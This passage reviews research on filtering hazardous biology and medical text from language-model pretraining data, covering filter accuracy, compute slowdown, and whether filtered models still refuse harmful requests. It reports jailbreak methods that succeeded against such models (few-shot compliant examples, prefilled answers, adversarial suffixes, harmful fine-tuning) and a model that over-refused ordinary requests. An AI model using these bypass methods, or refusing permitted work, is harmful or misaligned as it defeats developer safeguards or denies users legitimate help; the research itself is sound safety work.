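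Filtering also used little compute. The most compute-intensive version used 0.83% as much as training the model, and about half of that went into generating examples for the classifier.

Before any attack, circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered model after training worked about as well as filtering. It suppressed slightly more on the multiple-choice version and slightly less on the cloze version, and its effects on general ability were similarly small. Filtering is therefore worth a new pretraining run only if its effect is harder to undo than that of circuit breaking.

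### Why two versions of the same test disagree

O'Brien and colleagues rebuilt WMDP-Bio because a model could do well on it without knowing much biology. Someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46%, probably because question writers tend to word the correct option more carefully than the false ones. To find guessable questions, the researchers showed three models only the answer options. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and the researchers dropped the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that all three got right.

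Their own unfiltered model scored 73% on the dropped questions and 43% on the rest. The strong filter cut these scores to 49% and 35%. It is a little surprising that the filter also hurt performance on questions that models can supposedly guess. Perhaps a model needs some familiarity with the subject to notice that one option sounds more plausible than the others.

Chen and colleagues used the original WMDP questions and measured accuracy relative to the 25% expected from guessing, so these shortcuts make their result harder to interpret. If a model gets some answers right from clues in the wording, part of its score above 25% doesn't reflect hazardous knowledge, and even a perfect filter might not remove that part.

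The cloze version scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options together. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

A model that sees all four options can compare them and rule out one or two that conflict with ordinary biology. If it always rules out one wrong answer and guesses among the other three, it will score 33%, close to the filtered models' score. The cloze version doesn't allow this comparison, and the filtered models scored about 25% on it. This gap is what one would expect from a model that has lost the specific facts but still knows general biology and how multiple-choice tests work.

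But a score of 25% doesn't prove that the filtered model learned nothing about the subject. The cloze version is harder for every model, including the unfiltered one, and a model may have learned a fact yet give a low probability to the test's wording of it. The cloze version may therefore understate what the filtered model learned, though the multiple-choice version probably overstates it.

The researchers ruled out one simpler explanation, that filtering removes exam questions along with the biology and so leaves the model worse at taking tests. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, screened with the same blocklist. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

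### Filtering words instead of documents

These experiments deleted whole documents, but a document on an unwanted subject usually also contains text on other subjects. Rathi and Radford measured how much, using medicine as a proxy for an unwanted subject. Their classifier marked 18% of documents in a corpus of educational web pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Across the whole corpus, 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore deletes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical passages in the corpus.

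Token filtering avoids this by acting on individual words. Rathi and Radford call it loss masking when the unwanted words stay in the model's input, and removal when blank markers replace them.

Loss masking keeps the sentence intact, which helps the model learn from the harmless words around the medical ones. The drawback is that the model may learn what the medical words mean in order to predict what follows them. Wang and colleagues made use of this effect for toxic text, but it is a problem when the goal is to keep the model ignorant. Removing the medical words avoids this problem but leaves gaps in the text.

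Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50%. Whenever the two methods made models equally bad at predicting medical articles, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology articles.

### Compute slowdown

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted them into compute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered text and plotted how loss on medical articles falls as training compute grows. For each filtered model, they then used this curve to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is the ratio of the two:

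compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss

A slowdown of 10 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore makes a model with 1.8 billion parameters perform on medical text like one with about 330 million, and a 7,000-fold slowdown makes it perform like one with just over 20 million. That is smaller than the smallest model in the comparison, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the curve past the data. The exact number is less reliable than the finding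 that the two methods differ greatly.

Loss can also overstate how much knowledge filtering has removed. A model that has never been trained to write the word "catheter" will give it a very low probability everywhere, which raises the loss on medical text even where the model partly understands the passage. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model. They adjusted how readily the model predicted each word before they measured loss. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem, that loss favours a method which acts directly on the loss, so they also tested their largest models in other ways.

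Both document and token filtering brought the models close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Token filtering lowered scores more on two of the three medical tests, but the difference was much smaller than that between 30 and 7,000. A multiple-choice test can't show much further loss once a model is nearly guessing.

The methods differed more clearly in written answers. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions and had another language model grade the replies. After token filtering, the replies were correct at least ten times less often than the unfiltered model's (the paper's text gives a factor of 10, and a figure caption gives up to 20). Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave an answer about contaminated food, with some mistakes, while the model trained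 with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The models performed about equally well on everyday questions outside medicine.

The filter's effectiveness also depends on when it starts. In smaller models, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective by the same compute measure, so a developer can't expect to get the full benefit by filtering only the last part of the corpus.

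### Why the gap grows with model size

The slowdown was larger for bigger models with both kinds of filtering. The reason lies in how quickly each series of models improves. Loss falls roughly as a power of training compute, C, and the fall is slower on medical text for filtered models:

unfiltered loss = A × C^(−α)

filtered loss = B × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

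compute slowdown = (B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Because β is smaller than α, the last exponent is positive and the slowdown grows with compute. If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

A larger unfiltered model trains on more medical text and can absorb more of it. A larger filtered model also trains on more text, but hardly any of it is medical, so it learns about medicine mostly from related subjects and the medical text the filter missed.

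The slowdown can therefore grow even while the filtered model gets better at medicine. In these experiments, the filtered models' loss on medical text kept falling with scale, but more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss. The result is good news about how much a filter achieves compared with no filter, but less reassuring about whether a very large filtered model will stay below some fixed level of dangerous knowledge.

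*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the retained ones. The paper used a similar measure, the fraction of the unfiltered model's training needed to reach the filtered model's loss. Its results add evidence from a different group and from somewhat larger models, though these are still smaller than leading commercial ones.

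The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, and they recommend testing models with more than 7 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) identifies their experiment as the most relevant earlier work on scale, which suggests that evidence on scale is limited.

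### The cost to nearby sciences

General tests such as MMLU are too broad to reveal most of the damage a filter might do. Losses should appear first in subjects that share vocabulary and sources with the filtered subject, and the results mostly support this. Chen and colleagues found that strict filtering mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but did not affect other sciences or non-science subjects.

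These losses are small, but they depend on how the researchers separated the knowledge they wanted to remove from the knowledge they wanted to keep. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, so losing them counted as success. They did not count psychiatry, public health, epidemiology or pregnancy. A biologist might well count physiology and immunology as biology, and by that standard the filter did much more damage. O'Brien and colleagues likewise left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is a sensible way to test whether a filter removes what it is meant to remove, but it leaves open how useful the model would be to a virologist doing legitimate work.

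Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using two filters that drew the boundary of the subject differently. The weak filter deleted only biology articles. The strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because the researchers thought these contained biology too.

They compared both filters with their own method, which lets biology articles update only a small, dedicated set of the model's parameters. After training, they set those parameters to zero. At any given level of general knowledge, or of knowledge in neighbouring sciences, this removed more biology than either filter. However, the model needed about 6% more compute to learn everything else. The result suggests that some of the loss in neighbouring sciences comes from having to keep or delete whole articles, and could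 be avoided while still removing biology.

In some subjects, it may not be possible to separate hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It lists as open questions whether filters can limit such skills and whether removing one subject can have substantial unintended effects on another. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers, along with virology and nuclear physics, from the training data of models with 800 million parameters. But they removed the whole subject, so their experiment doesn't show whether a filter can remove knowledge used for attack while keeping knowledge used for defence.

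### What medicine and multiple-choice tests can stand for

Medicine is a convenient proxy for weapons knowledge because small models can learn some of it, but the two differ in important ways. Medicine is probably easier to separate from biology than dangerous virology is from useful virology. It is also common on the web, so an unfiltered model learns a lot of it and filtering can have a large effect. Text on dangerous laboratory methods is much rarer. An unfiltered model may learn little about them, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and a few documents missed by the filter could be a large share of the available text. The subjects that Roland and colleagues removed are closer to weapons knowledge in this respect, since each had only about 0.25% as many tokens as the main corpus.

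The researchers also knew roughly what the tests would cover when they designed their filters, which a developer might not know in practice. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist from a collection of papers that includes the sources of the WMDP-Bio questions. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their medical tests. Both teams therefore tested their filters on the kind of knowledge they had designed them to remove. The filters might work less well on dangerous knowledge that nobody thought to target.

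A multiple-choice score also doesn't necessarily reflect what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by training models on scientific papers that a language model had rewritten to make the biology false. This often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the subject's language to exploit clues in the questions.

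Even a perfect test of facts would leave out much of what an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio doesn't measure skills such as interpreting images or using software tools, which may be necessary to cause real harm. A model that can't recall a fact about a virus may still help someone plan experiments or find mistakes in a procedure. None of these groups ran the most direct test of whether filtering reduces such help, which would be to give people a practical task and compare how well they do with a filtered and an unfiltered model.

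## Whether filtered models still recognise and refuse harmful requests

People will still ask a filtered model for the knowledge it lacks, and developers want it to decline. A model that answers anyway may give confident nonsense, like the medical model that blamed botulism on bullying. Experiments on refusal have produced opposite results. A model trained on a web corpus without any harmful text complied with harmful requests slightly more often than an unfiltered one, but a model trained without medical words was easier to teach to refuse medical questions. The effect seems to depend largely on what a model can use to tell a forbidden request from a permitted one.

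### Removing harmful text from a web corpus

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models, varying how they treated harmful text. They scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score. They trained one model on the raw text and another only on documents that scored 0.

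For the other models, the researchers put the harmful material back in altered form. A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks. It turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for harmful help and the other politely refuses, then rewrote such dialogues as moral lessons in the style of educational web pages. In the last version, the researchers also scattered a special tag through harmful passages to mark them as unsafe.

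All the models then went through nearly the same post-training, which included examples of refusal. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Right after post-training, this rate was close to zero both for the standard model and for the one with the full treatment. Differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful, though training on them tends to make models refuse less. The table gives the rates after that step and the average accuracy on nine standard tests of general ability.

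| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safe text only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| All of these, with harmfulness tags | about 8% | – |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of filtering, and the filtered model's attack success rate was five points higher. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The two models did equally well on the general tests, so the filtered one was not simply weaker overall. But five points is a modest difference between two pretraining runs, and some of it could be chance. The result is better evidence that this filter failed to protect the model than that it made the model less safe.

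The filter removed historical records as well as instructions for causing harm. One page that the researchers rewrote, for example, shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. A model trained only on safe text is missing many such pages, and with them some of what people have written about why such acts are wrong.

The effects in the lower rows are much larger, but exposure to harmful material may not be the cause. The added texts contain warnings and refusals, so the model has already practised the behaviour that the test measures. A model trained on safe text plus refusals written from scratch might have done just as well, but the series doesn't include one. The timing of the tags clearly mattered, though. With tags added only during post-training, the attack success rate was about 30%, almost four times the rate with tags in pretraining.

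*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by some of the same researchers, gives further evidence against training on safe text alone. Its safe-only model was the least safe straight after pretraining. After post-training, it was still less safe than models that had switched to the rewritten material partway through pretraining. Models trained on this material early were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests. However, the study had no model trained on raw text, so it can't show whether filtering was worse than doing nothing. The models were about equally vulnerable to adversarial suffixes (strings of characters that an attacker optimises to make a model comply) unless the developer used the tags to steer the output.

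### Attacks on the models trained without harmful text

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, the standard one and one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They wanted to know why filtering seemed to work so much better in their own biology experiments. They tried to make each model comply with 250 harmful requests, and a language model graded whether the tested model attempted to help and whether it succeeded.

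The filtered and standard models differed most clearly under few-shot prompting, in which the attacker fills the prompt with harmful requests and compliant answers before asking the real question. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable. It was only slightly more resistant than the standard model to fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers. Both models were fairly resistant to adversarial suffixes and to direct manipulation of their internal activations.

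Circuit breaking protected the models effectively, but training them to comply with requests by giving incompetent answers did not. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the models were small and that larger ones might behave differently.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released after applying their full treatment. SafeLM refused nearly all direct harmful requests but often complied when the attacker supplied the first few characters of a compliant answer. Adding an optimised suffix to the request could also make it comply.

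SafeLM, by contrast, was too cautious with ordinary requests. It gave acceptable answers to 89% of a sample of 300, compared with 94% for a standard model, and did much worse on a test of following precise instructions. Maini and colleagues had found no such decline on harmless questions that sound harmful. SafeLM's pretraining data included many refusals, which are a more likely cause of the excess caution than the filter.

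### Teaching a model to refuse medical questions

Rathi and Radford studied a different case, where a developer has filtered one subject out of the pretraining data and wants the model to refuse questions about it. They took their largest models, already trained to chat, and fine-tuned each to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary requests normally. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

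The model trained with token removal, which blanks out medical words, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused hardly any more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves those words visible, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse in general.

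Rathi and Radford also trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal. Token removal again gave substantially more correct refusals than no filtering, while loss masking did about as well as no filtering. The document-filtered model now did only slightly worse and rarely refused ordinary requests. It had therefore refused too often before partly because of the form of the refusal, so the earlier result does not show that document filtering generally makes models refuse everything.

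The advantage of token removal also looks less impressive because the unfiltered model was a weak baseline. If the filtered model refused twice as often, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, even though the researchers had just trained it to refuse them. A developer with more refusal examples or a larger model might get good results without any filter.

The ordinary requests were probably an easy test as well. Rathi and Radford had removed medical questions from them and did not separately test questions close to medicine, such as those about nutrition or cell biology. An overcautious model would be most likely to refuse these by mistake.

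They also did not attack the refusals. Maini and colleagues measured how well refusals survived further training, whereas Rathi and Radford measured how readily a model learned to refuse. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

### Unfamiliar words as a signal

The filtered models were better than the unfiltered ones at spotting medical questions, which seems odd because they lacked medical knowledge. To investigate, Rathi and Radford trained probes on the models' activations to separate medical from non-medical words. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones. They did somewhat worse on small models with token filtering, but the gap closed as model size increased.

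The researchers then trained probes on a harder task, distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, using papers from a medical archive. Token-filtered models did substantially worse on this task than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models, but they could still distinguish either subject from non-medical text about as well as the others.

Rathi and Radford conclude that the filtered model distinguishes words that were in its training data from words that were not. A medical question contains many unfamiliar words, and refusal training only has to link that unfamiliarity to refusal, so the model can learn to refuse without learning what the words mean. But unfamiliarity can't distinguish neurology questions from infectious disease questions, because both subjects are unfamiliar.

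This would also explain why toxicity is different. Toxic sentences mostly use ordinary words, so a model can't recognise them by unfamiliar vocabulary and has to learn how people use those words to hurt each other. This fits the finding of Longpre and colleagues, and of the group that trained models on 4chan text, that exposure to toxicity can help a model recognise it.

The differences between the filtering methods fit this account reasonably well. Document filtering leaves many medical words in the corpus, so the model gets a weaker signal of unfamiliarity but can better tell medical subjects apart. Loss masking is harder to explain, because the model never learns to predict medical words, yet its refusals were no better than the unfiltered model's. Perhaps reading the words during training, which still happens with loss masking, is enough to make them familiar.

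This kind of refusal is coarse. A company might want its model to discuss recovery from a stroke but refuse questions about making a virus more contagious. If the company has filtered out both subjects, the model may have little basis for treating them differently, and couldn't answer well about strokes anyway. The company would have to separate the two subjects when filtering, by keeping neurology in the training data. Rathi and Radford consider coarse refusal sufficient for their purpose, since the model only has to decline questions it can't answer.

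The evidence for this limit comes from models with 61 million parameters, the smallest in the study. Larger models overcame a similar weakness on the easier task of separating medicine from everything else, and they might do so here too. Fine-tuning a model on medical text would also make the words familiar, so refusals that rely on unfamiliarity might weaken as the knowledge returns.

### Propensities and precise knowledge

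O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a filter's success depends on whether it targets knowledge or propensities. They expect filtering to provide a lasting safeguard for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus. Maini and colleagues, like the researchers who added 4chan text, had suggested that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true only of propensities, in which they include toxicity, complying with harmful requests and following a set of principles.

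Getting a model to comply with harmful requests should be easier than restoring the knowledge that filtering removed. Compliance is a single habit, which a model can learn from a few thousand examples or even from a prompt that demonstrates it. Knowledge of virology consists of many separate facts, and an attacker has to supply all the ones that matter.

The results from *Safety Pretraining* fit the hypothesis. Compliance with harmful requests is a propensity, and removing harmful text did not reduce it after fine-tuning. The few-shot attacks also fit, because the examples in the prompt demonstrate a habit without having to teach a subject. But these results do not independently confirm the hypothesis, because O'Brien and colleagues designed it partly to explain them. Their comparison also involves different models, filters and tests. *Safety Pretraining* used models about a quarter of the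 size of theirs and graded them on written answers instead of exam questions.

Welbl and colleagues found that stricter filters made models write much less toxic text, so O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is too strong in its simplest form, that filters don't work on propensities. It is more plausible if it concerns how well the improvement survives an attack.

The medical experiments only partly fit the hypothesis. Filtering removed medical knowledge, as predicted, but token removal also made refusal, which is a propensity, easier to teach. O'Brien and colleagues discuss what happens to the filtered knowledge or behaviour itself, and their distinction doesn't cover how a model that lacks knowledge will respond to requests for it. It also doesn't explain why token removal and document filtering affected refusal so differently when both target the same knowledge. The idea of unfamiliar words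 explains these results better.

The neurology probes showed that filtering also damaged the model's ability to tell two medical subjects apart, a form of recognition that depends on precise knowledge. By successfully removing knowledge, a filter can therefore leave a model unable to follow a detailed policy on using it.

The most relevant test would be to filter dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then try to bypass its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their biology models the usual chat training, and they report no such test.

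### Harmful requests in familiar words

Neither explanation settles what happens when a harmful request contains no unfamiliar words and the answer follows from harmless facts. For example, someone might ask which common medicine would endanger a person with a weak heart. Leaflets that warn patients about side effects contain the same information, so a filter can't remove it without removing the warnings.

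Li, Tang and colleagues studied this problem in an artificial world of drugs and the good or bad outcomes they cause. A text can state each fact starting from the drug or from the outcome. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning, but "heart failure can be caused by drug B" tells someone who wants to cause heart failure which drug to use. The researchers counted a statement as harmful only if it started from a bad outcome.

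They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text. One filter deleted all the harmful statements but kept the warnings, along with statements about good outcomes that went both from drug to outcome and from outcome to drug. After post-training, the model refused direct requests for a drug that would cause harm. But when the attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the model named a correct drug 30.6% of the time. After fine-tuning on harmless questions that also went from outcome to drug, it did so 43.2% of the time. The model had learned to work back from an outcome to a drug by training on the statements about good outcomes, and it could do the same for harmful outcomes.

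Rewriting the harmful statements as descriptions of dangerous behaviour did not stop the same two attacks, which succeeded 43% and 62% of the time. A stricter filter that removed every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

The permitted questions included some about harmful side effects, and the strict filter had deleted the answers to these. If such questions made up a third of the test and the model could no longer answer any of them, this alone would lower accuracy to about 49%. The filter may therefore have done little damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. The loss still matters for patients who want to know whether a drug is dangerous.

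This is a difficult case for the distinction between propensities and knowledge. The name of a drug that causes heart failure is as precise as any fact in virology, but a model can learn it both from a small set of documents that a filter can find and from what is implied by text the developer wants to keep. A filter can probably control precise knowledge only when the remaining text doesn't imply it. The inference is very easy in the artificial world, where the harmful answer is a single step from the warning, but dangerous laboratory work may require many steps that a model can't reconstruct as easily. Something similar may happen with images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced some unsafe pictures after researchers had removed every training image that looked suspicious.

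Li, Tang and colleagues propose teaching models directly to recognise harmful content. They insert a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of the pretraining text and train the model to keep judging its own output this way. In the artificial world, using the same data as the milder filter, this lowered the two success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%. Accuracy on permitted questions was 75%.

A model of 1.7 billion parameters trained with the same method on real web text recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model that had learned to give verdicts only in post-training. The web text came from a collection already filtered for quality and safety, so a model may not need much harmful text to learn to recognise harm, provided that the harmful text it does see is labelled. The protection depends on the developer controlling how people fine-tune and run the model, and it largely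 disappears when an attacker with the weights trains the model on harmful answers.

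## Filter errors: what slips through and what is deleted by mistake

Every filter described so far let through some text it should have removed and removed some it should have kept. The number of each kind of error depends on the filter's accuracy and on how rare hazardous text is. When hazardous text is very rare, even an accurate filter deletes many more harmless documents than hazardous ones, and missing a small share of the hazardous documents can leave tens of thousands of them in the corpus.

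### The arithmetic of rare documents

What a filter does to a corpus depends on its recall, r, and on two further quantities. The prevalence, p, is the share of documents that are hazardous. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless documents that the filter deletes by mistake. As a share of the whole corpus, the filter rightly deletes rp and wrongly deletes f(1 − p), which gives:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

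If 0.5% of the documents in a corpus of 400 million were hazardous, there would be 2 million hazardous documents. The corpus would be close in size to the 410 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for the first stage of training. A filter with 98% recall would catch 1.96 million of the hazardous documents and miss 40,000. If it also flagged 5% of the 398 million harmless documents, it would delete 19.9 million of them by mistake. Its precision would be 1.96 million out of 21.86 million, or about 9%, so it would remove about ten harmless documents for every hazardous one.

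Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would be only 9% even if the filter caught every hazardous document. The false-positive rate matters far more. To reach a precision of 50%, the developer would have to lower it to about 0.5%, roughly the prevalence of hazardous documents. If only 0.05% of the documents were hazardous, the original filter's precision would fall below 1%.

Wrongly deleting 19.9 million harmless documents shrinks the corpus by 5%, but a developer with more web text than the training run needs can replace them. The loss is more serious if the deleted documents come mostly from one field, such as immunology, because text on other subjects can't make up for them. The 40,000 documents the filter missed are only 0.01% of the corpus, but they may contain much of what the developer wanted to keep out.

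### Accuracy on a test set and in a corpus

The blocklist of technical terms that *Deep Ignorance* used to filter hazardous biology had 44% precision at 98% recall and removed over 8% of the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite these numbers to show how inaccurate filters can be, and they attribute the data loss to the low precision. But they credit the numbers to the paper's trained classifier, which checks the documents the blocklist flags. The numbers are also a poor guide to how the blocklist performs on a real corpus.

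O'Brien and colleagues measured filter errors on 30,330 test documents, of which 10,809 (36%) were hazardous. Their figures imply that the blocklist flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless documents, a false-positive rate of 69%. It flagged only 8.4% of all documents in the web corpus, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much higher.

The harmless test documents were unusually hard to classify. About two thirds consisted mostly of biology papers, or rewritten versions of them, which share a lot of vocabulary with hazardous papers. The other 6,637 were web pages that the researchers drew from those the blocklist had already flagged, so every one counted as a blocklist error. Without the web pages, the blocklist's precision was 58%.

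The blocklist's 44% precision in the test does not carry over to the corpus, for two reasons with opposite effects. Hazardous documents are much rarer in the corpus, which lowers precision. If 1% of documents were hazardous and the blocklist flagged 69% of the harmless ones, its precision would be only 1.4%. But ordinary web pages are much easier to tell apart from hazardous biology than biology papers are, which raises precision.

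The flagged web pages allow a better estimate. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, judge about 75,000 of them, and it labelled roughly 8,500 as hazardous. If that sample was representative and the labels were mostly correct, the blocklist's precision on web text is about 11%. Hazardous pages would then make up about 1% of the corpus, not counting any the blocklist missed, and the false-positive rate would be between 7% and 8%. These figures are close to those in the worked example.

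The blocklist makes so many mistakes because any two of its terms are enough to flag a page, and the terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" as well as the names of obscure viruses. The researchers kept only terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in hazardous papers, but they counted occurrences only in biology papers. A term that is fairly specific to hazardous research in those papers may appear on the web mostly in health advice and news reports.

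Recall on web text is harder to estimate. The only web pages in the test were ones the blocklist had flagged, so the test couldn't reveal hazardous pages that the blocklist had missed. The 98% figure comes almost entirely from scientific papers and from versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and the blocklist's terms came from other papers in the same collection. The blocklist would probably miss a forum post that described a laboratory method in everyday words, and the classifier wouldn't catch it either, since it only checks what the blocklist flags.

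The share of documents removed depends heavily on whether the classifier has the final say, and at what threshold:

| Filter | Removed from web text in the first stage | Removed from annealing text |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with threshold 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The classifier splits long documents into chunks, and the filter deletes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.0105, one passage scored as 1% likely to be hazardous is enough. Nearly 3% of the annealing documents fall between the two thresholds, so the stricter filter removed them even though the classifier scored them as more likely harmless than hazardous. The researchers chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing text, and they did little further tuning to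 avoid fitting the filter too closely to their tests.

### High scores on the wrong documents

Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from the WMDP benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, was also the best classifier on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

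Even so, adding the large model as a second stage behind the small one slightly raised the pretrained model's score on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A synthetic document answers a single question, so it is usually easy to classify, whereas a real page may mention a dangerous technique once in a long discussion of something else. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and that a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples. The two-stage design may also have contributed, because a second stage that can only clear documents flagged by the first can lower recall but never raise it. It may therefore let more hazardous text through unless the developer also makes the first stage stricter.

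Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the kind of information the researchers wanted to remove. This is a useful check on precision, but it can't show how much the filter missed, because the samples included only flagged documents.

Rathi and Radford's classifiers also scored well on educational web pages held out for testing, with an F1 of 0.894 for single tokens and 0.941 for whole documents. The higher score doesn't show that the document classifier is the better filter, because the two scores count different units and measure agreement with different labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the documents. For the tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's activations into features, some of which respond to recognisable topics. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token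 as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They acknowledge that these labels contain systematic errors, so a classifier that matched them perfectly would repeat those errors.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a classifier can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, which matters for subjects with few reliable labels. They trained a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter language model, used it to label new text, and trained a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at the token level but consistently less accurate at the document level. They also found that token filters were only slightly worse when each token took the label of its whole sentence or document instead of being labelled individually.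 A developer may therefore be able to build a token filter without expensive token labels, at least for a subject as well covered as medicine.

### What a missed document costs

To measure how much each kind of error matters, several groups have started with good labels and deliberately added errors. Comparing real filters can't show this because they differ in many ways at once.

Rathi and Radford flipped the labels of their best token classifier at random, turning some medical tokens into non-medical ones and the reverse. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the probability of a flip is q, the new error rate is:

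error rate = 1 − a(1 − q) − q(1 − a)

Their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping 10% of its labels raises the error rate to about 19% rather than 21%, because flipping a wrong label makes it right. They trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. The effectiveness of filtering, measured by the compute slowdown on medical text, fell sharply with the first added errors and then more and more slowly. The same improvement may therefore be worth more in a classifier that is already good than in a poor one.

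Flipping labels makes a filter both miss documents and delete others by mistake. To study missed documents alone, Shilov and colleagues used a corpus whose true labels they knew, a set of simple children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. They treated Spanish as the forget domain and let a chosen share of the Spanish stories through the filter. Loss on Spanish fell quickly when only a few stories got through, which means the model had learned a good deal of the language from them.

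Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, so their filter could remove only about half of the text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The filtered model still predicted text on these subjects as well as the unfiltered model did after 85% of its training.

Both results fit the usual pattern, in which loss falls quickly with the first examples of a subject and slowly after that. A filter therefore has to catch nearly all the examples to have much effect, and raising its recall from 50% to 60% may help little.

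### Buying recall with precision

One response is to lower the threshold and accept more false positives. In the worked example, suppose the developer could raise recall from 98% to 99.9% by letting the false-positive rate rise from 5% to 30%. The filter would miss 2,000 harmful documents instead of 40,000, but it would delete 119 million harmless ones instead of 19.9 million.

Rathi and Radford tested this trade-off by varying the share of tokens that their filter removed. With enough scale, more aggressive filters came closer to the goal of a model that predicts medical text badly and other text well. Rathi and Radford explain that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of everything else, and that a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But aggressive filters also made models of any given size worse at predicting both kinds of text,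 so a developer who wanted the extra recall would need a larger model and more training to compensate.

They conclude that even a bad classifier can make an effective filter if the developer has enough compute. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier, not a bad one. A lower threshold catches documents that scored just below the old one. It is unlikely to catch a harmful document that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, and it can't correct randomly flipped labels like those in their other experiment.

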